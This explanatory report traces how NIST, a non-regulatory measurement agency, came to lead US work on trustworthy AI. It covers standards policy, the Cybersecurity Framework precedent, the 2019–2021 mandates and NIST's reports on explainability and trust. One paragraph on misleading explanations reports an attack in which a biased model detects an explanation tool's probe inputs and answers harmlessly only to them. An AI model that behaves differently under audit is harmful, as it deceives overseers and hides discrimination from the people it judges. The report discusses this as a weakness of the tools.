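# NIST's trustworthy AI program and the US AI Safety Institute

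## What NIST is and how a measurement agency shapes policy

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement laboratory and part of the Department of Commerce. It maintains the country's units of measurement, tests technologies and publishes technical advice. It has no power to license products, inspect companies or fine anyone. Yet in November 2023, the government chose NIST to house the new US AI Safety Institute, which was set up to test the most advanced AI models.

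NIST cannot keep a model off the market, so it seems a strange choice for testing AI, since a test matters most when somebody can act on a bad result. Part of the explanation is that bodies with real power often adopt NIST's documents and make them binding on people whom NIST cannot bind itself. Companies will also tell an agency without enforcement powers things that they would hide from one that could punish them. NIST had relied on both long before it turned to advanced AI, most visibly in cybersecurity.

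### Measurements, tests and advice

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed it in 1988. According to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), its scientists set national standards for weights and measures, improved radio reception in the 1920s, created a DNA profiling standard and introduced an early digital computer.

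NIST's most basic service is calibration, in which it compares a customer's instrument with the national standard and reports the error. It also sells reference materials, which are samples whose composition or properties it has certified. A chemistry laboratory measures the sample on its own equipment, and if the result differs from the certificate, the laboratory knows its equipment or method is inaccurate.

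Technology evaluations apply this idea to machines and software. An *evaluation* is an organized attempt to find out what a system can do, or how it fails, under stated conditions. Elham Tabassi, then the head of NIST's trustworthy AI program, told Congress in autumn 2023 that the agency began evaluating automated fingerprint identification in the 1960s and later added face, iris and speaker recognition. The testimony, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, covers most of the agency's AI work. For search engines, NIST runs the Text Retrieval Conference, which builds shared collections of text so that research groups can test their systems on the same material. A 2010 NIST study estimated that without the conference, American internet users would have spent 3.5 billion more hours searching between 1999 and 2009. The figure warrants some caution because NIST was estimating its own usefulness,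 but it illustrates how a laboratory can influence an industry by giving everyone the same test.

A *benchmark* is narrower than an evaluation. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare one system with another. For example, Scale AI published DualChem in October 2026 to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). (CAISSI is the current name of NIST's AI institute.) An evaluation may use several benchmarks, or none, and may also have experts probe a model by hand. A well-known weakness of benchmarks is that a model trained on the questions will look better than it is. This should be less of a problem for the AI Technology Evaluation that NIST unveiled in July 2026, which grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new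 AI evaluation platform* (2026).

NIST works with two kinds of standards. A measurement standard is a physical reference, such as the one for the kilogram. A technical standard, the kind that matters for AI policy, is a document. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) defines technical standards broadly as rules, conditions, guidelines or characteristics for products and processes, meant for common and repeated use. It also includes definitions of terms and test methods. Private or international bodies write most of these documents, and NIST staff sit on the committees.

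A *guideline*, by contrast, is advice that NIST writes and publishes under its own name, usually after seeking public comment. No outside body votes on it. One current example is the draft *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the current administration's term for AI, and "uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from a model's help. NIST's best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is also a guideline.

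### The limits in the statute

A section of the U.S. Code (2021) sets out NIST's powers in two lists, one of thirteen functions and one of twenty-seven permitted activities. Their verbs are mild, such as "assist", "develop", "cooperate", "advise" and "coordinate". The lists let NIST "certify" only measuring apparatus and reference materials, not commercial products. Even for weights and measures, NIST's job is to cooperate with the states on uniform laws and methods of inspection, not to send out inspectors. The lists do give it room to test, since they cover developing methods for testing "materials, mechanisms, structures, equipment, and systems" and research on standards and test methods for computers. But they don't oblige companies to hand over systems for testing.

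Congress has explicitly restricted NIST's powers in one field, cyber risks to critical infrastructure such as power grids and transport. A 2014 amendment forbids NIST to require particular solutions or products, or to dictate their design. It also bars every federal, state, tribal and local agency from using information that companies give NIST for this work to regulate anybody, though existing duties to report to a regulator still apply. A company can therefore tell NIST about its weaknesses without a regulator using that information against it. The protection covers only this cybersecurity work, so a company that shows NIST an unreleased AI model cannot rely on it.

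### How voluntary documents acquire force

The simplest way for NIST to shape policy is to publish advice that people follow because they find it useful or because their customers expect it. This can have a large effect in a field where nobody is sure what good practice looks like and a government document provides a respectable answer.

Procurement has a stronger effect because the US government is an enormous customer, and once an agency writes a NIST document into a contract, the supplier has to comply or lose the sale. Legislatures and regulators can go further by citing the document in a law or rule. A company that ignores it then faces whatever penalties that law or rule carries, and the regulator can impose them without NIST's involvement.

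International standards are the slowest route for NIST's influence and perhaps the one with the widest reach. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed on principles for writing these standards, partly because governments draw on them for mandatory technical rules. US trade law also requires federal agencies to consider international standards and, where appropriate, to base their own on them. An idea that NIST staff bring to an international committee can therefore appear years later in the law of a country where NIST has no authority.

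In all of these cases except the first, someone other than NIST compels compliance. This makes NIST's influence hard to assess. It can be large, but NIST does not control it, and a president, legislature or purchasing office that gives a document force can also take that force away.

### The coordinating role

In the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* (1996), which became law in March 1996, Congress also told NIST to coordinate federal agencies' use of private-sector standards and to coordinate "conformity assessment", the testing, inspection and certification used to show that a product meets its requirements. The same section requires all federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, and to take part in those bodies' work where this serves the public interest. An agency head who finds this unlawful or impractical may use other standards,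 but must explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

OMB's Circular A-119 sets out how agencies should apply the Act. Under its 2016 revision, a *voluntary consensus standard* must come from a body that is open to interested parties, lets no single interest dominate, follows due process and hears appeals. The body must also decide by consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement, not necessarily unanimity. Agencies are to prefer these standards to "government-unique" ones, which the government develops for its own use. Where possible, they should choose standards that state the required result and leave the method open.

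The duty leaves agencies considerable discretion, because each agency decides for itself whether a standard is "impractical". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines that term to include a standard that would fail to serve the agency's needs or would be less useful than another one. OMB's circular also creates no new grounds to sue. NIST chairs the interagency committee on standards policy, passes agencies' explanations on to OMB and issues guidance on conformity assessment. It has no control or oversight over other agencies' standards work, according to the *U.S. Standards System* guide on StandardsPortal.org. Congress raised NIST's standing somewhat in 2017, when it authorized the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to serve as the president's principal adviser on standards policy, but the role is advisory and other agencies remain free to disagree.

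NIST's guidelines do not fit neatly into this scheme. A document that NIST writes for private companies is not a voluntary consensus standard, because no consensus body developed or adopted it. It is not really government-unique either, because the government is not its main intended user. The Act and the circular explain why NIST is the natural convener when a new technology needs standards, but they give its guidelines no legal weight, which has had to come from elsewhere.

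### The Cybersecurity Framework as precedent

The Cybersecurity Framework is the best example of how this happens. In *Executive Order 13636* (2013), issued on February 12, President Obama gave NIST one year to lead the development of a framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure. The framework had to draw on voluntary consensus standards and industry practice as far as possible. NIST's *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1* explains that the agency was chosen because it was non-regulatory and an unbiased source of scientific data and practices.

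NIST began two weeks later with a public request for information, which drew over 270 responses. It broadcast the first workshop online from Washington in April, then held four more at universities in Pittsburgh, San Diego, the Dallas area and Raleigh. After the Pittsburgh meeting, NIST's staff summarized what they had heard, shared the summaries with industry and used them to write the first draft. They developed later drafts in much the same way. NIST had an annotated outline in July and a full document by the end of August. It received over 200 comments on the preliminary version during a 45-day comment period, and published version 1.0 on the deadline, February 12, 2014. By NIST's count, more than 3,000 people attended the workshops.

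The result is a document about *risk management*, which means working out what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how bad it would be, deciding which risks to reduce and which to accept, and checking again as things change. The framework's core lists the outcomes an organization should achieve and points to existing standards that describe how. An organization compares its present state with the outcomes it wants and works on the gaps. NIST later built its AI framework around outcomes too.

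When an agency writes rules of conduct with the people who will follow them, those people may weaken the rules. According to NIST's history, the Pittsburgh workshop helped it understand, among other things, which topics the framework should avoid. This probably made the framework easier to adopt, but it may also have made it less demanding. The attendance figures can't show which effect was larger.

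The plan never relied on voluntary adoption alone, though. The same 2013 order, issued before NIST had written any of the framework, outlined two of the ways compliance could become mandatory. Obama asked the Defense Department and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, for advice on writing security standards into federal contracts. He also told the agencies that regulate critical infrastructure to report whether they had clear authority to set requirements based on the framework.

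The next administration made the framework mandatory for federal agencies. In *Executive Order 13800* (2017), issued on May 11, President Trump told every agency head to start using the framework immediately and to report within 90 days which risks the agency had reduced, which it had accepted and why. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the previous administration had given no such explicit direction. "Departments and agencies will practice what we preach," said Tom Bossert, Trump's homeland security adviser, in remarks that MeriTalk reported. The order covers the framework "or any successor document", so NIST can change what federal agencies have to follow by publishing a new version, as it did in February 2024.

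The framework stayed voluntary for private companies, but it spread anyway. NIST (2019) reported that by the framework's fifth anniversary, people had downloaded it more than half a million times and it was available in Hebrew, Italian, Japanese and Spanish. Version 2.0 passed three million views and downloads within two years, according to NIST's *Celebrating Two Years of CSF 2.0!* (2026). Downloads are weak evidence of influence because they don't show whether networks became more secure. Better evidence is that the framework has increasingly appeared in state and federal regulations and in federal grant programs, according to the National Law Review's *NIST Expands Cybersecurity Framework with Release of Version 2.0* (2024).

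The Cybersecurity Framework is a fairly good precedent for writing AI guidance, but it organized standards and practices that already existed, and AI had far fewer of them. Tabassi told Congress in 2023 that NIST's efforts were only a small portion of the research needed to test and evaluate trustworthy AI systems. The framework also never required NIST to examine anyone's network, whereas testing an advanced AI model before its release requires access to the model, which depends on the developer's consent.

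### The institute's three names

The NIST body that does this testing, "the institute" for short, has changed its name twice. The dates of the first two names come from EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The third name came after President Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". Dinner's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. Reuters was using the institute's third name by October 12, 2026, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

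- November 2023 to June 2025: US AI Safety Institute (USAISI)
- June 2025 to autumn 2026: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)
- Since autumn 2026: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)

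## How NIST was given the AI assignment, 2019 to 2021

NIST had been testing fingerprint matchers and search engines for decades before the government asked it to work on AI as a separate subject. President Trump signed an order in February 2019 asking NIST for a plan, and in January 2021 Congress added AI to NIST's governing statute and set a deadline for a risk management framework. Between those dates, Trump signed another order on AI. It doesn't mention NIST, but NIST lists it among the sources of its work.

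### The order of February 2019

Trump signed *Executive Order 13859* on February 11, 2019, to keep the United States ahead in AI. Most of the order deals with research budgets, government data, computing resources and worker training. One subsection gave NIST 180 days to write a plan for federal involvement in technical standards "and related tools" for reliable, robust and trustworthy AI systems. The plan had to cover the government's priority needs, the standards bodies that agencies should join, and the opportunities and challenges for American leadership. It also had to follow OMB's Circular A-119, which favors voluntary consensus standards.

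The order treats trust mainly as a condition for adoption. One of its principles calls for developing standards and reducing barriers to "the safe testing and deployment of AI technologies", so that new industries can grow. NIST took much the same view and wrote in its plan that more trust would speed up adoption. These early documents offer little support for using standards to hold back a dangerous system.

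### Which areas were ready

NIST submitted *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) on August 9, a day before the deadline. Tabassi, Carnahan and colleagues wrote it after a public request for information, a workshop and comments on a draft. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private organization that represents the United States in international standards bodies, sent a joint response for its members, as it reported in *NIST Releases Plan for Federal Engagement to Develop Technical Standards and Tools* (2019).

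The plan sorts AI standards into nine areas. It records where standards already existed and judges which areas were ready for more.

| Area | Any standards available in 2019? | NIST's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and terminology | Yes | Ready |
| Data and knowledge | Yes | Data ready; no verdict on knowledge |
| Human interaction | Yes | Ready |
| Metrics | Yes | Ready |
| Networking | Yes | Ready |
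| Performance testing and reporting | Yes | Ready |
| Safety | Yes | Still forming |
| Risk management | Yes | Still forming |
| Trustworthiness | No | Partly still forming, for example explainability and security |

NIST probably described safety and risk management as already having standards but still forming because it counted standards written for older technologies. Its example for risk management is an international standard on information security, which applies to an AI system as it would to any other software but doesn't cover how a model learns.

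Trustworthiness was the only area with no standards available. NIST used the word to cover accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security, and conceded that people had only a limited ability to measure it. It therefore wanted research to come before standards. A standard set too early can fail to reflect the technology and hinder innovation, while one set too late may not be adopted because the dominant companies have already built around something else.

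NIST's work on rescue robots shows the sequence it had in mind. It developed test methods for comparing ground and aerial robots, the comparisons helped buyers choose between models, and ASTM International, a private standards body, then took up the methods to turn them into standards. But a rescue robot has a fairly clear job, and NIST acknowledged that its successful evaluations each covered a single domain and that AI needed tests across many more.

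In the plan, NIST expressed the most doubt about ethics. The people it consulted broadly agreed that AI standards had to account for social and ethical questions, but NIST wrote that it was unclear how to do this or whether the science was good enough yet.

### How coordination works in practice

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Since October 2017, it has been the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint committee on information technology run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

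SC 42's members are national standards bodies, so ANSI casts the American vote and the US government has none. A project starts as a proposal, becomes a working draft and then goes through rounds of comments from the members. To become an international standard, it needs the approval of at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. Federal agencies take part much earlier, when they and many other participants, mostly from companies, work out the American position. If NIST thinks a definition in a draft is wrong, it has to persuade the other American participants first, and they then have to persuade the other national bodies.

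The plan describes four levels of involvement for an agency. *Monitoring* means following the work, and *participating* means commenting on drafts or attending as an observer. *Influencing* means working directly with the main players and sharing expertise with them. *Leading* means running a group, editing a document or taking a seat on a standards body's board. In SC 42's project on bias, for example, a monitoring agency would read each draft, while a leading agency might supply the editor who writes it.

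There was a good case for getting involved in SC 42 early. NIST argued that committees settle early on who leads and what a standard will cover. In August 2019, SC 42 had published just three documents, all on big data. It had working drafts on AI terminology and on a framework for machine learning, and its projects on bias, the robustness of neural networks, trustworthiness and risk management were at the proposal stage.

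Trump's order had asked NIST to identify the bodies that agencies should join. NIST listed many bodies and their projects in an appendix but gave none of them priority, because federal policy leaves each agency to decide according to its own needs. This followed the policy, but it meant that the plan could not direct the government's few experts to the bodies where they would be most useful.

The results were modest. In *A Report to Congress*, dated March 1, 2022, NIST said that a White House subcommittee had made Tabassi the government's AI standards coordinator, and that a working group of agencies had existed since April 2021 to agree on common positions on draft standards. In response to a questionnaire from Tabassi, nearly all the agencies said that AI mattered to their work, but their direct participation in AI standards was "minimal", in some cases because they lacked the resources.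 Several added that their needs differed too much for easy coordination. The 2019 plan had urged "deeper, consistent, long-term engagement", but NIST could not make any agency provide it.

### Why the plan preferred private consensus

NIST proposed relying on AI standards developed outside the government, which the law and the circular favored. The plan repeats the circular's practical reasons: the government saves the cost of developing its own standards, suppliers don't have to build a special version for one customer, and most of the experts are in private companies. NIST added that AI standards should be flexible and avoid locking in particular technologies. A government rule can do this too, but it is usually harder to revise.

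Foreign competition was another reason. The plan warns that some governments manage standards centrally and use them to support domestic industry, sometimes at the expense of open competition. It doesn't name a country, but the 2022 report names China and announces a year-long study of its role in international standards bodies over the previous ten years. It would be hard for the United States to object to other governments steering these bodies if it openly did the same.

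These arguments work better for some areas than for others. Companies have a reason to agree on a common data format because it lets their products work together, but they have less to gain from a demanding safety test that their own products might fail. To address this, the plan favors bodies that are open to outsiders, including ethicists and economists. But being open doesn't pay for anyone's time, and even federal agencies told NIST that they couldn't afford to take part as much as they wanted.

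### The order of December 2020

Trump signed *Executive Order 13960* (2020) on December 3, 2020, a month after losing the election. It sets nine principles for how civilian agencies use AI. Their use must be:

- lawful and respectful of the nation's values
- purposeful and performance-driven
- accurate, reliable and effective
- safe, secure and resilient
- understandable
- responsible and traceable
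- regularly monitored
- transparent
- accountable

Unlike NIST's plan, the order places some requirements on agencies. They must list their uses of AI every year and fix or retire any they find that conflict with the order. The order exempts defense and national security systems, AI inside common commercial products, and research.

The order gave OMB the job of turning the principles into policy. It gave NIST no task, though it directed agencies to continue using voluntary consensus standards where available. NIST says in *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* that it later reflected the principles in the AI Risk Management Framework. The order probably made NIST's work more useful to other agencies, because an official who must ensure that a system is "accurate, reliable, and effective" needs a way to check.

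### What Congress required

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the annual defense bill. Section 5301 adds a section on AI to NIST's own statute. This made the assignment more durable than an executive order, which the next president can cancel. According to the U.S. Code, NIST "shall":

- advance collaborative frameworks, standards, guidelines and related methods for AI
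- support the development of a "risk-mitigation framework" for deploying AI systems
- support technical standards and guidelines that promote trustworthy AI systems
- support technical standards and guidelines for testing AI training data and applications for bias

NIST also had to take part in developing AI standards. Within one year, it had to produce guidance on voluntary data sharing between companies, research centers and agencies, and best practices for documenting AI training data sets. This documentation was to cover where the data came from, why it was collected, its authorized uses and which populations it left out. Under the next section of the Act, which AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021) reproduces, NIST had to seek the views of universities, companies, civil society and experts in social science, ethics and law.

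A longer list covers what NIST's director "may" do, including research on the safety and robustness of AI systems, benchmarks, auditing methods and cooperative research agreements. This gave NIST clear authority to study how AI systems fail, including under attack, but companies still did not have to give NIST their systems.

The best-known duty is to develop a risk management framework. Congress gave NIST two years from January 1, 2021, which is why the AI RMF dates from January 2023. NIST released it on January 26, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, about three and a half weeks after the two years ended. The law says only that the director "shall work to develop" a framework in that time.

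Congress required the framework to offer standards, methods and practices for developing trustworthy AI systems, assessing their trustworthiness and reducing their risks. It had to include case studies, draw on voluntary consensus standards and industry practice, and align with international standards where appropriate. It also had to be voluntary and could not require anyone to use particular products or services.

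The law also required NIST to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness. It lists twelve: explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification and interpretability. It also allows others that are common to all sectors. The list is rather mixed, since bias is a fault, validation and verification are engineering tasks, and ethics is a field of thought. Only explainability, safety and security also appear in NIST's 2019 list. Most of the additions concern how AI treats people, the area in which NIST had doubted that the science could support standards.

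Only seventeen months before the Act, NIST had also described risk management as an area that was still forming. Congress could still reasonably ask for a framework, because an organization can start looking for risks before anyone knows how to measure them precisely. But asking so early made it likely that the framework would be stronger on process than on measurement.

That weakness is central to a later criticism. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi (2025) argues that people who look to NIST for software and AI safety standards misplace their faith, because in its recent risk frameworks NIST disavows concrete metrics and outcomes and invites voluntary participation where stable mandates are needed. Congress is at least partly responsible for the voluntary approach, since it wrote "voluntary" into the law. But it also asked for ways to assess trustworthiness, so it is harder for NIST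 to blame Congress for the lack of metrics Choi describes.

To pay for this work, the Act authorized $64 million for fiscal year 2021, $70.4 million for 2022, $77.44 million for 2023, $85.18 million for 2024 and $93.7 million for 2025. The amounts rise by 10% a year and total about $391 million. In *The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2021), the technology vendor DLT put the figure for the whole Act at nearly $6.5 billion over five years, so this is roughly 6% of the total. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress decides separately each year how much money an agency gets.

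### The Commission's advice

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an expert body Congress had created to advise on AI and defense, published its final report on March 1, 2021, two months after the Act became law. One chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, warned that agencies had no common metrics for judging whether an AI system would perform as intended. It argued that testing methods for older systems were not enough and that AI would need "an entirely new type" of testing.

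The commissioners recommended that NIST provide standards, performance metrics and tools for judging how much confidence to place in AI models, their data, their training environments and their predicted outcomes. They also recommended that NIST lead the AI community in creating these and update them regularly. This work was closer to NIST's traditional laboratory work than the framework was, and arguably more difficult. The commissioners wanted results that would help an official decide whether to rely on a particular system. Their recommendation had no legal force and, unlike the framework, no deadline.

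### Both parties, and before the chatbots

Both parties supported the assignment. President Trump, a Republican, ordered the 2019 plan. Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021) explains that the Act's provisions on NIST built on bills from both the House and the Senate. Democrats controlled the House at the time, and Republicans controlled the Senate. Trump then vetoed the defense bill that contained the Act, for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, which neither party had on its own. Under President Biden, NIST kept carrying out the 2019 plan, and in August 2022 Congress told the agency to continue the tasks in the 2020 Act and to set up testbeds for AI systems.

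Large language models played no visible part in how NIST got the AI assignment. NIST's examples of AI in 2019 were assistants, computer vision, biomedical research, unmanned vehicles, game-playing software and facial recognition. The Commission described AI failures in terms of false positives and false negatives from perception and classification systems. The House bill behind the Act dates from March 12, 2020, more than two and a half years before ChatGPT. It also came more than two months before OpenAI presented GPT-3, the language model that first drew wide attention to the technology.

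The Act also created a committee to advise the president on many subjects, including "progress toward artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The section on NIST has no similar provision.

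## The reports on explanation and trust, 2020 to 2021

NIST had conceded in its 2019 plan that people had only a limited ability to measure properties such as explainability. In August 2020, the agency published a draft report on what counts as a good explanation from an AI system. In spring 2021, it added a report on the psychology of explanation and a draft on why people trust machines. These documents mostly define terms, which a measurement agency has to do before it can build a test, and none of them includes a test.

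### Four principles and one refused loan

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the final version of the 2020 draft, propose four principles for AI systems that have to be explainable:

- *Explanation*: the system "delivers or contains accompanying evidence or reason(s) for outputs and/or processes".
- *Meaningful*: its explanations are "understandable to the intended consumer(s)".
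- *Explanation accuracy*: each one gives the true reason for the output, a faithful account of the system's process, or both.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system works only under the conditions its designers intended, and only "when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output".

An output is a decision or action, such as refusing a loan. The process is everything behind it, including the system's design and data.

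Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications from 0 to 100, and the bank refuses anyone below 50. One applicant scores 42 and gets a letter citing too much debt for her income. The letter meets the explanation principle because it contains a reason. Even a false or unreadable reason would be enough, since the principle sets no standard of quality. The letter is also meaningful because the applicant understands it and knows to pay off some debt.

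But suppose that halving her debts would raise her score only to 44, while a longer credit history would raise it to 61. Then the letter is meaningful but inaccurate, and the applicant may spend a year paying off debts only to be refused again. The bank could also make the opposite mistake and send her the model's full equation, which would be accurate but meaningless to her. Phillips and colleagues recognize this tension and allow simplified explanations, so a short letter isn't inaccurate merely because it leaves things out.

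The refusal might still be sound. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of a decision from the accuracy of its explanation. Researchers had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

The knowledge limits principle matters if, say, the applicant has just arrived from abroad and the bank trained its model only on people with American credit records. The model should then return no score, and an employee should review the application. The same should happen if her file is so incomplete that the model's confidence falls below a set threshold. The report's own example is a bird classifier, which shouldn't name a species when a user uploads a picture of an apple or a very blurry picture of a bird.

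### Explaining a result and knowing what it means

In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Broniatowski (2021) argues that explainability and interpretability are separate requirements, although computer scientists often use the words interchangeably. An *explanation* describes the mechanism that produced an output. An *interpretation* relates the output to a person's goals and the system's purpose. When a car's check-engine light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. An applicant who receives the full equation behind a decision has an accurate explanation but doesn't know what to do next.

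The distinction rests on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people take in information. According to the theory, people encode the same information in several forms at once. A *verbatim* form keeps the detail, such as a 6% chance of rain, and a *gist* keeps the essential meaning, such as "almost certainly dry". People form both in parallel rather than deriving the gist from the verbatim form. They prefer to decide using the simplest gist that still distinguishes between their options, so more detail doesn't automatically bring more understanding.

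Experts rely on gist more than novices do, but their gist draws on more knowledge. Broniatowski gives the example of a program that sorts cases into two equally common classes and is right 26.7% of the time. A novice might rank it below a program that is right 52.4% of the time. An expert sees that the second program is hardly better than a coin toss, and that reversing every answer from the first would make it right 73.3% of the time.

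Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, already requires American lenders to disclose their principal reasons for refusing credit and to describe accurately the factors they considered. For the refused applicant, a full explanation would list the model's coefficients and show how her score fell below 50. The interpretation would be that she has too little credit history and should build one up. Broniatowski's explainability is close to explanation accuracy, one of the four principles, and his interpretability is close to another, that explanations be meaningful. NIST's later framework included both terms in one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

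Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of either property will suit everybody, because people differ in their skill with numbers and their taste for detail, though a measure for a particular audience might be possible. This seems plausible, but much of the evidence comes from how people handle texts, medical risks and numbers, and less from people using AI. Broniatowski does cite one experiment with a model that used only a few features, which should have made it easier to follow. The simpler model didn't improve people's predictions and may have made them worse at correcting its mistakes.

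### Explanations that mislead

Some models, such as small decision trees, are simple enough for a person to read. For the rest, developers often use separate software to produce a *post-hoc* explanation. LIME, a well-known tool, takes one decision and feeds the model many slightly altered copies of the input. It then fits a simple formula to the results and reports how much each feature mattered. For the loan, it would vary the applicant's income, debts and credit history and record how the score changed.

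This can reveal faults. In one case Broniatowski describes, LIME showed that an image classifier had mistaken a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. But the simple formula is a second model whose results only correlate with those of the first, and it may fail for inputs that differ much from the original input.

Developers can also exploit differences between the two models. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack in which a developer wraps a biased model in code that detects the altered copies. The system discriminates against real applicants but gives harmless answers to the copies, so the tool does not detect the bias.

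Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should build models that people can understand from the start. Rudin denies the common objection that such models are generally less accurate. Phillips and colleagues report both positions without choosing between them. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Rudin described an image network that identifies a bird by adding up scores for its resemblance to known species, so that a person can follow each step. Rudin acknowledged that such networks were much less popular than black boxes. Rudin's advice looks right for a loan model with a few dozen inputs, since the bank would have little reason to approximate a model it could read.

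### What the commenters asked for and what NIST changed

NIST lists 54 submissions on the 2020 draft, from companies, trade associations, researchers and private individuals. One practical complaint was that the principles came without a metric. Burt and Hall (2020) wrote *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper* for bnh.ai, a firm that advises clients on the legal and technical sides of AI. They reported that organizations feared spending years and millions of dollars on an explanation technique only to find that it was inaccurate or that regulators rejected it. They suggested that developers create artificial data in which the true reasons for each outcome are known and check whether the technique finds them. Developers could also change the model slightly and see whether the explanations stay the same.

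Researchers made similar complaints about the whole field. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) objected that developers often start from an untested idea of what explains a result and never check whether the resulting explanations help users accomplish anything. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, pointed out that nobody had a precise theory of how people interpret AI explanations, so researchers had to validate each explanation separately. They proposed such a theory for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a decision.

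Google (2020) objected to the draft's call for reasons "for all outputs", arguing that some systems need no explanation. A person who dislikes a film recommendation, for example, can scroll past it. Google added that a general account of how a system works is sometimes more useful than reasons for each output. Kwan, of San José State University, noted that the principles covered outputs but not the quality of the inputs.

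The comments led NIST to hold a workshop, and several changes in the final report match what people had asked for:

- The first principle no longer covers "all outputs" and allows explanations of processes, which include information about the data.
- Phillips and colleagues state that some AI systems may not need explanations.
- A new section reviews how researchers test explanations. One method deletes the pixels that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model becomes less sure of its answer.
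- Another new section covers risks, for example that a series of explanations could expose a company's trade secrets.

NIST didn't recommend any of the tests it reviewed, and it left out tests of knowledge limits because it had found little work on them. Given the state of the research, it was right not to set a universal score, but it could have recommended a few minimum checks that a bank could have used, such as the stability test that Burt and Hall proposed.

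The final report also compares AI with people, who do badly on the same principles. Jurors often misunderstand forensic scientists, and people invent reasons for their own decisions. A human decision-maker would therefore not necessarily explain a refusal better than AI. But this is a weak excuse for a bank whose model explains refusals badly, because the bank can test its model far more thoroughly than it can test a loan officer.

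### Trust and trustworthiness

Even an accurate and meaningful explanation may not persuade anyone to rely on a system. In their draft *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2021), Stanton and Jensen therefore separate trustworthiness from trust. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, such as its accuracy or security, while trust is a state of the user that depends on how trustworthy the system appears to that person. They borrow an older example of identical automated banking machines that some people used and others avoided.

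Their model expresses a user's trust in a system, in a given context, as a number between 0 and 1:

Trust = user trust potential × user experience × perceived technical trustworthiness

User trust potential is a person's general readiness to trust AI, and user experience is mainly how usable the system is. Perceived technical trustworthiness is a sum over nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. Each one contributes:

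weight × (measured value ÷ risk)

The weights reflect how much each characteristic matters to the user and add up to 1. Risk runs from 1 to 10.

Stanton and Jensen compare a doctor using a diagnostic system in critical care with a student using a music recommender. They give no numbers for trust potential or user experience, so the last row below uses assumed values of 0.8 and 0.9 for both people. That row also uses a corrected accuracy weight for the doctor in place of the printed 0.1238.

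| | Doctor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Risk | 10 | 2 |
| Accuracy ÷ risk | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Weight of accuracy | 9/65 = 0.138 | 9/44 = 0.205 |
| Contribution of accuracy | 0.012 | 0.092 |
| Sum for all nine characteristics | 0.074 | 0.288 |
| Trust | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The student's trust is about four times the doctor's, although the medical system scores at least as well on all nine characteristics. It makes sense for the doctor to trust less, because a wrong diagnosis does more harm than a bad song, but the gap is too large. Since the weights add up to 1 and the formula divides every value by the risk, the total cannot exceed 1 divided by the risk. A perfect diagnostic system would therefore score only 0.1 in critical care, and the model would predict that hardly any doctor would trust it. Stanton and Jensen call the calculation illustrative, and their open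 questions include how to rate risk and what scale to use.

The formula also has no term for whether the trust is deserved. Stanton and Jensen hoped that studying trust would help large parts of the population accept AI, but their draft describes an experiment in which distrust was useful. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them. Most guessed "add two" and tried only sequences that fitted their guess, so they often missed the real rule, which was that the numbers increase. Participants whom the researchers had primed with distrust were more likely to try sequences that did not fit their guess.

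NIST (2021) invited comments on the draft until July 30, 2021. It withdrew the draft on January 4, 2023, about three weeks before releasing the AI RMF, and gave no reason in the withdrawal notice.

### Language models that explain themselves

In its comment, Google used the language model GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, as an example. Google argued that a literal account of how those weights produced an answer would be incomprehensible to a person and infeasible to compute for every output. This problem has since become much more important. When a user asks one of today's chatbots why it gave an answer, it writes a reason in ordinary words instead of giving a literal account.

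The four principles still work as definitions here, but they are not equally useful. Any written reason meets the explanation principle. Chatbots can also do well on the meaningful principle, because a user can ask for a simpler version or question a particular step. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that allowed this kind of two-way exchange, so that part of their report is now out of date.

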